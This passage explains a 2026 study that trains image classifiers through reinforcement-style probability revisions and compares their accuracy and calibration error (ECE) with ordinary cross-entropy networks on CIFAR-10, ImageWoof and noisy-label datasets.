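The methods so far change the target or the weight of each example. Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, keep the target of cross-entropy and change how the network approaches it. Their classifier starts with equal probabilities for all classes and revises them in up to 20 steps. At each step it draws new probabilities at random from a distribution that it has learned, and its reward is the increase in the log probability of the label:

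reward = log p_new(label) − log p_old(label)

With ten classes, a move from 0.1 to 0.4 gives a reward of 1.39, and a further move to 0.8 gives 0.69. Training makes revisions with above-average rewards more likely. A second network output estimates how much reward further revisions would bring. After training, the classifier stops revising once this estimate reaches zero.

Kallel and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions are the true class probabilities, just as with cross-entropy. But the classifier approaches them more slowly. It learns only from differences in reward between the predictions it has tried, and the training algorithm limits how far its predictions can change in each round. When they used an algorithm with a looser limit, training was faster but ECE was higher.

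On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's confidence was close to its maximum within tens of epochs. The new classifier's confidence rose more slowly than its accuracy, so it was strongly underconfident at first, with an ECE above 60% that fell as confidence caught up. At equal training accuracy, the new classifier was also more accurate on validation images. Accuracy and confidence therefore don't have to rise together as they do with cross-entropy.

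The final results are mixed. The researchers tested the methods on ten datasets, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for each method. The table shows four of the datasets, including CIFAR-10 with two sets of labels from human annotators. ImageWoof contains photographs of dog breeds.

| Data | Ordinary: accuracy (%) | Ordinary: ECE (%) | Reinforcement: accuracy (%) | Reinforcement: ECE (%) |
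|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 4.9 | 92.6 | 3.0 |
| ImageWoof | 82.1 | 8.5 | 85.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong labels | 85.7 | 1.1 | 88.0 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels | 75.4 | 17.6 | 73.6 | 28.4 |

Accuracy was higher on seven of the ten datasets, but ECE was lower on only five. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from how the researchers chose checkpoints. They used the lowest validation loss, which an ordinary network reaches before its accuracy peaks. When they used validation accuracy instead, the difference in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 3.9 to 0.7 percentage points, although ECE was still 2.9%, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary network.

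When many labels are wrong, slow growth in confidence can leave a classifier underconfident. With 40% wrong labels and checkpoints chosen by accuracy, the new classifier was right 77.9% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 58.9%. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate, which was 22.1%, so most of the calibration error must come from underconfidence. The classifier was meant to have low confidence on noisy data, but its confidence was far below its accuracy.

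Kallel and colleagues leave combining their method with temperature scaling to future work. Scaling can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so it might help their classifier most on the noisy datasets. It would also help the ordinary networks, so the classifier's advantage on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageWoof could shrink, as it did for focal loss. The gain in accuracy would remain, but training takes about ten times as long.
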